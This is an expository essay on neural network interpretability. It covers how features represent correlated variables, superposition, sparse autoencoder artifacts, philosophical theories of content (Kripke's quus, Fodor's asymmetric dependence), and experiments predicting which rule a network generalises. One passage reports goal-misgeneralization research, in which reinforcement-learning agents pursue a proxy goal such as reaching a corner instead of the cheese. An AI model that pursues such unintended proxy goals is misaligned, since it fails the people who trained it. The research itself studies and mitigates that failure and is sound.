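The network in the Trifeature experiment could ignore one of the variables. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied a small network that needed both. They trained it on lists of 32 zeros and ones to produce two outputs. The easy output had to repeat one of the values, and the hard output had to report whether the number of ones among four other values was odd. The two correct answers were statistically independent, and the network learned both perfectly.

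In the layer just before the outputs, however, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's activations and the hard answer for about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*. Both still affected the outputs. Shifting the activations along the easy variable's direction flipped the easy answers and left the hard ones unchanged. Shifting them along the hard variable's direction flipped only the hard answers, unless the shift was extremely large.

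The easy variable took up a larger share of the activations than the hard one, partly because the network learned it first. The network learned the easy variable almost at once, and that variable's share kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard variable first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a complicated variable in several ways, each with different intermediate steps, which spreads the variable's activity over more patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the activity related to the hard variable's four inputs and also trained on it first, the gap disappeared. Frequency also had an effect, since a variable present in 10% of the examples took up less of the variance than an equally difficult one present in half.

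This makes it harder to determine what a feature represents by comparing how strongly each variable shows up in the activations. Suppose colour accounts for ten times as much of a layer's activity as shape. The network may be ignoring shape, or it may be using shape just as reliably as colour and storing it more compactly. Researchers often simplify activations by keeping only the few directions with the most variance, but in the experiment with the hard and easy variables, those directions showed only the easy one.

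The preference for colour also depends on the architecture and the task. When the same team trained image networks to report colour, texture and shape together, the activations of plain convolutional networks favoured colour. Those of ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, strongly favoured shape, even though ResNets also learned colour fastest. The property a network learns first therefore doesn't always dominate its activations. When each image contained three objects and the networks gave yes/no answers, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape. These results don't contradict the earlier ResNet-50 result, because the networks in that experiment needed only one of two coinciding properties.

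### Variables that a network merges

A network can also store two variables in one direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that compress a list of variables into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct the list. Such a network can store more variables than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles, which the paper calls superposition. The drawback is interference, where activating one variable also slightly activates others.

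In one set of experiments, variables came in pairs that were always active together, but their strengths were drawn independently between 0 and 1. When the networks had enough dimensions, they stored the two members of a pair at right angles, which avoids interference. With six variables in two dimensions this was impossible, so the members of a pair were stored side by side. As the variables became active more often, pairs began to merge. The network then kept only (*a* + *b*)/√2, where *a* and *b* are now the two variables, and discarded the difference (*a* − *b*)/√2. No pairs merged when the variables were active on less than about 5% of examples, and all three pairs merged at between 25% and 50%.

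Merging a pair of variables saves room and loses little of the signal, because their sum carries far more of it than their difference. When a pair is active, the mean square of (*a* + *b*)/√2 is 7/12 and that of (*a* − *b*)/√2 is 1/12. Discarding the difference still adds some error, which creates some pressure to keep the variables apart. If the strengths matched as well, as they do for "red" and "square" in training, the difference would always be zero. Discarding it would then add no error, and the network could use the room for something else. The resulting direction would be an equal mixture of the candidates, as in the two-input network with *a* = *b*.

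In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that this account too readily treats interference as noise. They trained similar networks to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The networks gave related directions to words that tend to occur together, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. These arrangements were more common when the network had few dimensions or when training included weight decay. In the idealised case, storing *d* variables separately requires squared weights that add up to about *d*, while using their correlations requires a total of only *m*, the number of dimensions available.

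A direction named "Christmas" in such a network therefore responds partly to other words that often appear with "Christmas". This usually improves the reconstruction, but Prieto and colleagues note that the contribution from related words becomes less accurate when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. So a variable can become part of how the network stores another even when the two only tend to occur together.

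### What this does to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder trained on a network's activations may merge two variables that the network keeps apart. The autoencoder represents the activations as a longer list of numbers called latents, each with its own direction in activation space. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are variables to find mixes correlated variables together.

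In one example, a network has two directions at right angles. The first is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on another 10%. The autoencoder has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along the first direction, the mean squared error is 0.10. Tilting it towards the second, so that the second contributes about 30% as much as the first, cuts the error to about 0.07. Training therefore produces the mixture, although the pure direction would be easier to interpret. When two variables tend not to occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other.

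Chanin and colleagues also looked for this effect in two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions, compared with random directions. Narrow autoencoders showed far more mixing than wide ones, but even the widest, with 65,536 latents, showed some. In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", which appears in the code for such links.

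In small examples by Chanin and colleagues, an autoencoder with enough latents separated variables that were merely correlated. But when one variable occurs only together with another, even a wide autoencoder can fail in a different way, which they call absorption. A latent for cities in the United States may not fire on New York because a more specific latent fires instead. They also cite Till's finding that an autoencoder may learn a "red triangle" latent in addition to those for "red" and "triangle".

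Adding latents to an autoencoder does not help separate variables that always coincide. If two perpendicular directions of length 1 are always active together with strength 1, a single latent pointing between them reconstructs both exactly with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Two separate latents also reconstruct them exactly, but their activations add up to 2, so a penalty on total activation favours the single latent. An autoencoder trained on the red squares and blue circles would therefore tend to merge redness and squareness even if the network had a separate direction for each. The result would look like one ambiguous feature, although the ambiguity came from the autoencoder.

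*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports similar mixing when researchers allow too few latents to be active at once. Its experiment used five artificial variables, of which two were active on average, and an autoencoder limited to 1.8 active latents. The unwanted component went from negative to positive as the correlation went from −0.5 to 0.5, and it vanished when the correlation was zero. In line with this result, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that an autoencoder's underlying variables can be identified, assuming that different variables seldom occur together.

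A possible remedy is to change the network instead of the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed autoencoder whose directions are far enough apart that each activation has only one decomposition. This makes the directions recoverable, but it doesn't determine how to label them.

### When the variables sometimes disagree

Training data often contain a few examples on which the variables disagree, and these can in principle determine which variable the network uses. Suppose the two-input network has *a* = *b* = 1, and *u* and *v* are each +1 or −1 equally often. The correct output is *u*, and *v* differs from it on a fraction *q* of the examples. The error is then lowest only at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0.

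Gradient descent approaches this solution at two speeds. The sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ approaches its final value at a rate of 2 − 2*q*, because nearly every example helps to correct it. The difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ approaches its final value at a rate of 2*q*, because only the examples where *u* and *v* disagree help to correct it. If they disagree on one example in a hundred, the difference takes 99 times as long to converge. The network therefore first comes close to ½*u* + ½*v*, then slowly shifts weight from *v* to *u*.

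At that halfway point the network's mean squared error is only about 0.01, so if training stops there, the network keeps a mixture of the variables even though the data distinguish them. A researcher could use the examples where the variables differ to tell which one fits better, but not whether the network had finished learning it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a related result for agents that learn from rewards. Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner. If the share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates, an agent that always heads for the corner can count as fully trained. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't show that training will produce it.

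In their experiments, agents given ordinary training did pursue the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes separated it from the intended one, both in the cheese task and in a task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. The share needed therefore depends on the task.

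Exceptions also have more effect if training concentrates on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that picks mazes with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese isn't in its usual place, so the adversary keeps selecting those mazes. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when 1% of the mazes were exceptions. The most advanced version worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of exceptions tested, down to one maze in 100,000, but it was given the exact best score for each maze. When the adversary had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it sometimes chose mazes badly in the task with keys and chests.

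All this assumes that the reward is correct in the exceptional mazes. In the red-square case, somebody would first have to decide how to label a red circle. These experiments also measured the agents' behaviour, not what any feature represented, though a change in behaviour requires some change inside the network.

Frequent disagreement doesn't guarantee that the more reliable variable wins, either. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on a hard variable that matched the label 90% of the time and an easy one whose reliability they varied. The network preferred the easy variable even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The two variables must have disagreed on at least a tenth of the examples, and on those the hard variable matched the label more often than the easy one. However, the training set had only 256 examples, and more data might have helped. In the Trifeature images,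 where one property predicted every label and another matched it 90% of the time, training always strengthened the fully reliable one.

More training examples help only if the variables disagree in some of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, on artificial data, raising a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the rate at which a method selected the right variables from 0.20 to 1.0. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the rate from 0.70 to 1.0. These gains don't show which change is more effective, because the second started from a higher baseline and both reached the maximum. But the paper also reports that extra samples help less once diversity is high, which fits the calculation above, where progress depends on how often the variables disagree.

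The missing combinations can be useful even without labels. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) considers a case where colour, shape and label always coincide and a first network has learned to use colour. The method trains a second network to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples from outside the training distribution. The paper proves that the second network will use shape. In the red-square example, the first network would answer yes to a red circle and no to a blue square, so the second would have to answer no to the circle and yes to the square. The unlabelled images must include red circles or blue squares, because colour and shape give the same answer on red squares and blue circles. The method produces a network for each candidate variable, but somebody still has to choose between them.

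### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general link between varied data and features that people can name. They studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a game with randomly generated level layouts and a coin at the end of each level. In one layer they found features that seemed to detect coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. Features in other layers were much harder to interpret. The game varied the arrangement of objects but used only a handful of pictures to draw them, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorised combinations of colours.

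"Understanding RL Vision" proposes the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops interpretable features when its training data are varied enough, and usually doesn't otherwise. The variety has to be at the same level of abstraction as the features. The reasoning is that a network trained on data with little variety can memorise its examples and has no need for general features. Diversity doesn't guarantee interpretable features, since a feature must also be useful for the task, but the paper suggests that it is enough in most cases.

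To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of eight features in each agent made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the average of the four ratings and the average of the two agents' scores on new levels.

| Levels in training | Features judged interpretable | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
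| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

The trend is strong, but the interpretability ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven". They tried varying the game's images, but this did not make one standard visualisation method work. They took this as a sign that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

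Langosco and colleagues later showed a further limit by moving the coin away from the end of the level. Agents trained on the ordinary game generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same, even though one of its features had looked like a coin detector and its estimate of its own success had seemed to depend on coins. Throughout training, the coin had always been at the end of the level, so an agent that reached one also reached the other. The random layouts varied almost everything except this, so training on 100,000 levels separated the two goals no better than training on 100.

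## What the weights already fix about unseen inputs

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun without changing the agents' weights. Those weights already determined what an agent would do if the coin was somewhere else, before anyone had built such a level. Similarly, a feature's activation is calculated from the input and the weights, so once training stops, it has a definite value for every input the network can accept.

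This suggests an account on which a feature represents the variable that matches its dispositions, meaning how it would respond to any input, whether or not that input ever occurs. The account doesn't depend on the feature's history or use. A feature can be disposed to fire on red circles even if nobody ever draws one, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. When a distribution shift separates "red" from "square", it reveals a difference in the feature's responses that the weights had already fixed.

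For the red-square feature, the two types of image missing from training are enough to separate the four candidates.

| Response to red circles | Response to blue squares | Matching variable |
|---|---|---|
| fires | silent | red |
| silent | fires | square |
| silent | silent | red and square |
| fires | fires | red or square |

Each pair of responses matches exactly one candidate. If the account is right, the training images alone left the feature's content undetermined, and the network's responses to two drawings would show which candidate the feature represents. The account also implies that a randomly generated copy of the network would represent the same things as the trained one, which theories that base content on a network's history deny.

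### Problems with relying on responses

The table applies only if the feature responds to all red circles in the same way. If images also vary in size and position, as in the earlier count, eight patterns never occur in training: four kinds of red circle and four kinds of blue square. The feature can respond to these in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and only four of those match the original candidates. Suppose it fires on three of the four kinds of red circle and on no blue squares. "Red" then agrees with it on seven of the eight patterns, "red and square" on five, "red or square" on three and "square" on one. "Red" seems the natural choice in this case, with the failure to fire on one kind of red circle treated as a mistake. If the feature fires on only two kinds of red circle, "red" and "red and square" each agree with it on six patterns.

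A strict dispositional theory avoids such ties, because exactly one of the 256 functions matches every response. However, that function might be "red, unless the image is a small circle on the left". Using a simpler name, such as "red", requires deciding how much the name may disagree with the responses, and the dispositions don't determine that.

A theory that uses unseen inputs to settle what a feature represents also has to specify which of them count. An image network accepts any grid of pixel values, and almost all such grids look like static. Others are adversarial images, like the panda that a network labelled a gibbon. If every possible input counts, few features in a real network will represent anything as simple as red, because some meaningless pattern will probably make them fire. If only sensible images count, the theory needs a definition of "sensible" that doesn't assume what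 the feature represents.

The allowed inputs could be all the images that the engineers' drawing program can produce when it sets colour and shape independently. The feature might match "red" perfectly on those images, but it would match "red in an image from this program" equally well. Fodor raised the same difficulty about a state that, in good light, only dogs cause.

The variable a feature matches can also depend on which unseen inputs are considered. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes experiments in which small transformers handled slight shifts in their inputs but failed sharply as the inputs moved further from the training data. A feature that behaved this way might match "red" on a narrow set of unseen inputs but match no familiar variable on a wider set.

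Further training can change a feature's dispositions. Suppose engineers add red circles to the training data with the same label as blue circles, and the feature stops firing on them. On the dispositional account, the feature represented red before and represents something else now, so the new training did not correct a mistake, though most people would say it did. A feature therefore has its content only relative to a particular set of weights, much as a glass is fragile only until someone toughens it. If a network keeps learning during use, the first red circle it receives may both reveal the old disposition and start to change it, so a clean test requires frozen weights.

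The most serious difficulty is that a feature is disposed to make mistakes. If it fires on red things and also on orange things in dim light, a theory that counts every response must give it the content "red or dimly lit orange", which is the disjunction problem again. Including unseen inputs makes this worse, because they provide many more opportunities for error than the training images did. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this objection, along with two others, in an argument about whether anything determines what a person means by a word.

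### Plus and quus

Kripke published the argument in 1982 as an interpretation of Ludwig Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out step by step. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

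*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Her past answers fit both functions. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. Kripke's sceptic agrees that it is a wild idea that she meant quus, but asks her to name a fact that makes it false. She may use complete knowledge of her own mind and past behaviour, so if she can't find such a fact, the reason isn't a lack of evidence. The sceptic is therefore arguing for indeterminacy, not just underdetermination.

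She might reply that she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps of objects together. But she also learned the word "count" from a limited number of examples, so the sceptic can ask the same question about that word. A better reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, and that this disposition made it true that she meant addition.

Kripke saw three problems with the idea that her dispositions determine what she means. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she could add them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to match addition for every pair of numbers she could handle and differ only for the rest. Second, people make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and on this view she is correctly calculating some strange function. Third, if she means addition, she *should* answer 125,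 but her dispositions only determine what she *would* answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves a "should" of this kind.

Simon Blackburn answered the first problem by pointing out that ordinary dispositions have no such limits. A glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would not have to change to break there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude that she is a potential world champion.

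Jared Warren tried to solve the error problem by counting only a person's stable dispositions in normal situations, such as when she isn't drunk or exhausted. She means addition if, in those situations, she nearly always gives the sum and the proportion of other answers falls towards zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is also true of someone who means quus but reliably gives the sum by mistake. To exclude her, the definition of a normal situation would have to require that she mean addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Warren could respond that his theory rules out such a person, but it would then also imply that someone who forgets to carry even when sober and rested has made no mistake.

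David Lewis argued that adding is more natural than "quadding", which gives different answers from adding once the numbers get large. Critics reply that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which functions are natural. This objection doesn't apply to Lewis's view of a feature's content, since a feature has no knowledge of what it represents. But naturalness gives no reason to prefer "red" to "square" as a feature's content when both fit the training data equally well.

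### Dispositions that researchers can compute

Kripke also considered whether a machine could settle the matter by embodying addition. But a calculator is also finite, and it can break. He argued that if a slipping gear makes it show 5, this is a malfunction only because its designer intended it to add. Nobody designed the red-square feature, so there is no designer's intention to appeal to.

The finitude problem mostly disappears for a network with a fixed input size. The weights determine the response to every possible image, and although nobody could test them all, a researcher could test any given image without imagining a larger network. A quus-like variable therefore can't differ from "red" only on images that are impossible to test. The problem remains for a language model that does arithmetic, because some sums are too long to fit in its input.

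A language model's weights fix how probable each answer to 68 + 57 is, and anyone with access to the model can check. Barman and colleagues reject the appeal to dispositions for language models. They ask how anyone could know that a model has a disposition to add and not to "quadd", and they argue that a disposition formed on one set of inputs gives no reason to expect the right answers on a larger set. This is a good reason not to trust a limited test, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about what the model would do.

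Models tested by Barman and colleagues answered almost all sums correctly when the numbers were no longer than those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. The team also examined six ways of helping models with unfamiliar inputs. Many extended the range of correct answers, but none eliminated the collapse.

These models behave somewhat as if they had learned quus. On the dispositional account, such a model computes a function that matches addition up to a certain length, and none of its answers are mistakes. Barman and colleagues conclude that it has not learned the rule for addition, because they would expect the accuracy of a model that had learned it to fall gradually as numbers got longer. The model may also be able to add but misread long numbers. Barman and colleagues note that performance on longer sums depends strongly on how a network encodes position, which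 fits this explanation. We can't tell from the model's answers alone which of the three descriptions is right.

The error problem therefore applies to networks as much as to people. Even if researchers could compute all of a feature's responses, they would not know which ones are mistakes. Kripke's solution was that a community corrects people whose answers depart from its practice. As Barman and colleagues point out, a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgements about particular cases. The red-square network's benchmark contains no judgement about red circles.

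### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to identify errors by ranking a state's causes. A cow at night can trigger a man's "horse" state because it looks like a horse. If horses didn't trigger the state, the cow wouldn't either. But if the man learned to recognise cows in the dark, they would stop triggering the state and horses would still trigger it. Fodor called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and on his theory it means that the state represents horses and the cow triggers it in error.

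As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a state represents *X* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that *X*s cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because *X*s do, and *X*s would still cause it if the other thing did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which cause came first.

The third condition deals with Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivation doesn't represent food.

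Researchers can easily try this on a network, because they can break a causal link by setting a weight to zero. The two-input network from the previous section had the output 0.9*u* + 0.1*v*, where *u* measures redness and *v* measures squareness. It normally outputs 1 for a red square. The table shows the effect of removing one link at a time.

| Threshold for firing | Red square without the colour link | Red square without the shape link | Content |
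|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1, silent | 0.9, silent | red and square |
| 0.5 | 0.1, silent | 0.9, fires | red |
| 0.05 | 0.1, fires | 0.9, fires | none |

With a threshold of 0.95, only red squares make the feature fire, so no other causes need to depend on them. With a threshold of 0.5, squares make it fire in training only because they are red. With a threshold of 0.05, red and square are independent causes, so neither meets the second condition.

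"Red or square" also fails at the lowest threshold if we apply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reasoning about jade. "Jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. If either had stopped triggering thoughts of jade, the other would have stopped too, so the dependence was symmetric. Breaking the link with either mineral would also have broken the link with jade in general. The theory therefore implies that those thoughts represented neither mineral, nor jade. Similarly, without the colour link, some red or square things would no longer make the feature fire.

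At the two higher thresholds, the theory gives the same content as the feature's dispositions because the feature adds its two inputs. With the shape link removed, the feature outputs 0.9 for a red square, which is also its normal output for a red circle. Removing the link therefore has the same effect on the output as changing the square to a circle.

Asymmetric dependence can go further than dispositions by classifying some of the feature's responses as errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an orange circle has a redness of 0.6. The output is 0.54, so the feature fires. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would stop it firing on the orange circle but not on a red one, and no equally small change would stop it firing on the red circle but not on the orange one. The response to orange therefore depends on the response to red, and counts as an error. But the same reasoning applies to shades of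 red. Raising the threshold to 0.89 would exclude all but the purest reds, so the theory risks making the content "the purest red" or, in a real network, whatever activates the feature most strongly.

One standard criticism of the theory is that a microelectrode could trigger a "horse" state whether or not horses did, which would violate the second condition. Interpretability researchers intervene in the same way whenever they set a feature's activation by hand.

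The distality problem also arises again, because the pattern of light that a horse casts on the retina would trigger the state even without the horse. Fodor replied that the content could not be any definite list of patterns, because almost any glimpse or sound can make someone with the right background beliefs think of a horse. This reply is less convincing for a simple image network, because its weights determine exactly which pixel patterns make the feature fire.

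Critics also ask why cows should trigger the state only because horses do. Answering that people mistake cows for horses would be circular, because it assumes that the state already represents horses, which is what the theory is meant to explain. A network can avoid this circularity because orange and red reach the feature through the same weight, which explains the dependence between them without assuming what the feature represents.

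Boghossian argues in *Naturalizing Content* that Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence relies on an assumption Fodor had criticised in others. Theories based on normal conditions assume that there are situations in which only horses can trigger the "horse" state, and Fodor wanted to do without such situations. Boghossian concludes that the other causes can depend on horses only if there is a possible situation in which horses are the only cause. Without one, nothing would distinguish "horse" from more complicated candidates for what the state represents. If he is right, asymmetric dependence faces the same problems as the theories it was meant to replace.

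### Triangular and trilateral

Some variables agree on every possible input. For example, a closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides. A feature that fires on triangles therefore fits both descriptions, and no distribution shift could introduce an input on which they differ.

Some variables match on every input a network can receive only because its inputs leave something out. For example, a network that receives black-and-white images can't distinguish a red square from a green one of the same brightness, but colour images would show the difference. Being triangular and being trilateral would match whatever the inputs included, because every polygon with three angles also has three sides.

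According to the modal theory, properties are identical if they necessarily apply to the same things. "Triangular" and "trilateral" then name one property, so there is no choice to make between them. *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* (Marshall, 2022) defends the theory against an objection Elliott Sober made in 1982.

Sober imagined a machine with two detectors in a row. The first lets a piece of wire through only if it forms a closed figure with straight sides. The second lets straight-sided pieces through only if they have three angles. It would accept an open figure with four sides, which has three angles, so it responds to angles and not to sides. Sober says that a triangular wire passes through both detectors because it has three angles, not because it has three sides. If only one of these properties caused the result, they can't be the same property.

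Marshall replies that at the second detector, only the wire's three angles matter. Having three angles is not the same as being triangular, as the open figure shows. While the wire is in the first detector, its closed, straight-sided shape and its three angles together cause it to pass through the whole machine. Sober needs a reason to combine these two facts into the single cause "being triangular" that doesn't apply equally to "being trilateral". It isn't enough that the wire would not have passed if it had not been triangular, because it also would not have passed if it had not been trilateral. Marshall argues that other attempts either fail in a similar way or need a principle that would refute the modal theory without the machine.

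A network could likewise detect triangles by counting either corners or sides, and its counting units would respond differently to open figures depending on which it counted. The method could also affect which mistakes the final feature makes. If a coin covers one corner of a triangle, a network that counts visible corners may miss the triangle while one that counts sides recognises it. But missing it is an error whether we call the feature "triangular" or "trilateral", because the figure is both. Unlike the choice between "red" and "square", the choice between these two names never changes which responses are errors. If a feature's content is just the condition under which it should fire, both names describe the same content.

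People's thoughts seem to make finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of telling someone either that they have a 40% chance of getting a job or that they have a 60% chance of not getting it. The two statements are necessarily equivalent, but people are more inclined to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first. Similarly, everyone knows that woodchucks are woodchucks, but someone might need a zoologist to tell them that woodchucks are whistle-pigs. One explanation is that these are different contents, and another is that people can think of the same fact in different ways. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Hyperintensionality* allows for the second explanation by separating the question of whether necessarily equivalent facts are identical from the corresponding question about language.

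A person can think about a figure's sides without thinking about its angles because they have a separate concept of each and can use the two in different inferences. A classifier that uses its triangle feature only to output "triangle" can't do this, so there is little reason to attribute two contents to the feature. A language model that can reason about sides and angles separately is more like a person. Evidence that one of its features represents "trilateral" and not "triangular" would have to come from how the model computes and uses the feature, because no input could fit one description without fitting the other.

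## Predicting the divergence from inside the network

A network's weights fix its response to every input, but people often don't know before it goes into use which new inputs it will receive, so they can only observe it on inputs like those in its training data. To test whether its internal activity on these familiar inputs predicts its response to new ones, researchers have trained many networks on data that two rules fit equally well, and compared each network's internal activity with its later responses.

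### A hundred copies of one model

Test scores on familiar inputs don't show which rule a network has learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples. On a test set from the same source as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the examples.

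The team then used a test set that distinguishes using grammar from using a shortcut, which is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

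Grammar and the shortcut sometimes gave different answers in the ordinary data. In one such test example, the first sentence says a man left one horse behind and borrowed another, and the second sentence swaps the two horses. All 100 copies got it wrong. Such examples evidently had too little effect on the overall score to tell the copies apart.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues. They found that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so the copies differ internally as well as in behaviour. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, and moving from one to another means passing through weights that fit the data worse.

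Gradient descent's biases towards some variables therefore don't always determine which one a network learns. In an earlier experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, two rules fitted the training set. Some types of network learned the same rule in every run, while other types learned one rule in some runs and the other rule in the rest. A label that is right for a feature in one run may be wrong for its counterpart in the next, even if both runs used the same data and procedure.

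### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked for internal signs of the rule a network would follow. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. Two rules fit the training labels:

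- Equal count: accept if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- Properly nested: accept if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*.

| Example | Equal count | Properly nested | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | training |
| `()))` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | accept | reject | only in the later test |

Every properly nested string has equal counts, so only strings like the one in the last row can distinguish the rules. The training set contained 200,000 different strings, split evenly between the two familiar types, and each model was trained on it for five epochs.

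The team trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay. The 15 models of each design differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The team then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting.

Of the 270 models, 66 accepted all of these strings, as the equal-count rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to the nesting rule, but only three models rejected them all. When Li and colleagues plotted the models by their answers, these two groups formed clusters, and so did an unexpected group of 18 that accepted new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. Most of the remaining models fell between the two planned rules.

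The 18 models can't have used the first symbol alone on familiar strings, because they would have misclassified half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that an early stage of training left behind a circuit for the first symbol, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. In support of this, all 18 were one-layer models trained without weight decay, which tends to remove circuits that are no longer useful. But the same answers fit a single rule that accepts any string with equal counts and an opening bracket as its first symbol. This third candidate agrees with the other two on every training string, although the experiment was designed around only two.

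Depth had a large effect. No one-layer model learned nesting, two-layer models mostly tended towards it, and three-layer models varied widely. Chance mattered too, and in the most extreme case, two models trained identically except for a random seed differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of new strings they rejected.

### Attention heads that predict the rule

For each position in a string, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and each weight determines how much information the head takes from that position. The models gave their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined the weights that each head assigned from there. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates the weights of all violations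 from those of all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

Familiar strings can provide this evidence because the two rules give the same answers on them but require different steps. Both rules reject `()))`, but only the nesting rule depends on where the closing brackets first outnumber the opening ones. The red-square network may provide similar evidence. If an early-layer unit receives only a small patch from the middle of a red square, its input contains the hue but no corners. A researcher could therefore use training images alone to tell hue units from corner units, and then check which of them the feature's weights connect to.

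Hierarchical heads did predict the rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, and 68% of the models that rejected most of them had such a head. The 96% is partly due to two-layer models tending towards nesting anyway. To allow for this, Li and colleagues compared three ways of predicting which models would fall in the nesting cluster. The scores below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen model from that cluster above a randomly chosen model from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5.

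| Basis for the prediction | Other models of the same designs | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The network's design was the best predictor of the divergence when that design was familiar, but it was almost useless for an unseen combination of depth and weight decay, where evidence from inside the network still helped.

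Li and colleagues could guess beforehand that heads tracking violations would be associated with nesting, but to confirm this they needed many models whose behaviour on the new strings they could check. Someone with a single network and no way to produce the new inputs could not confirm such a guess.

They repeated the test with 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model had to begin its question with "does". Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front fits the training sentences, and so does moving the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules conflict on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first would start the question with "doesn't" instead of "does".

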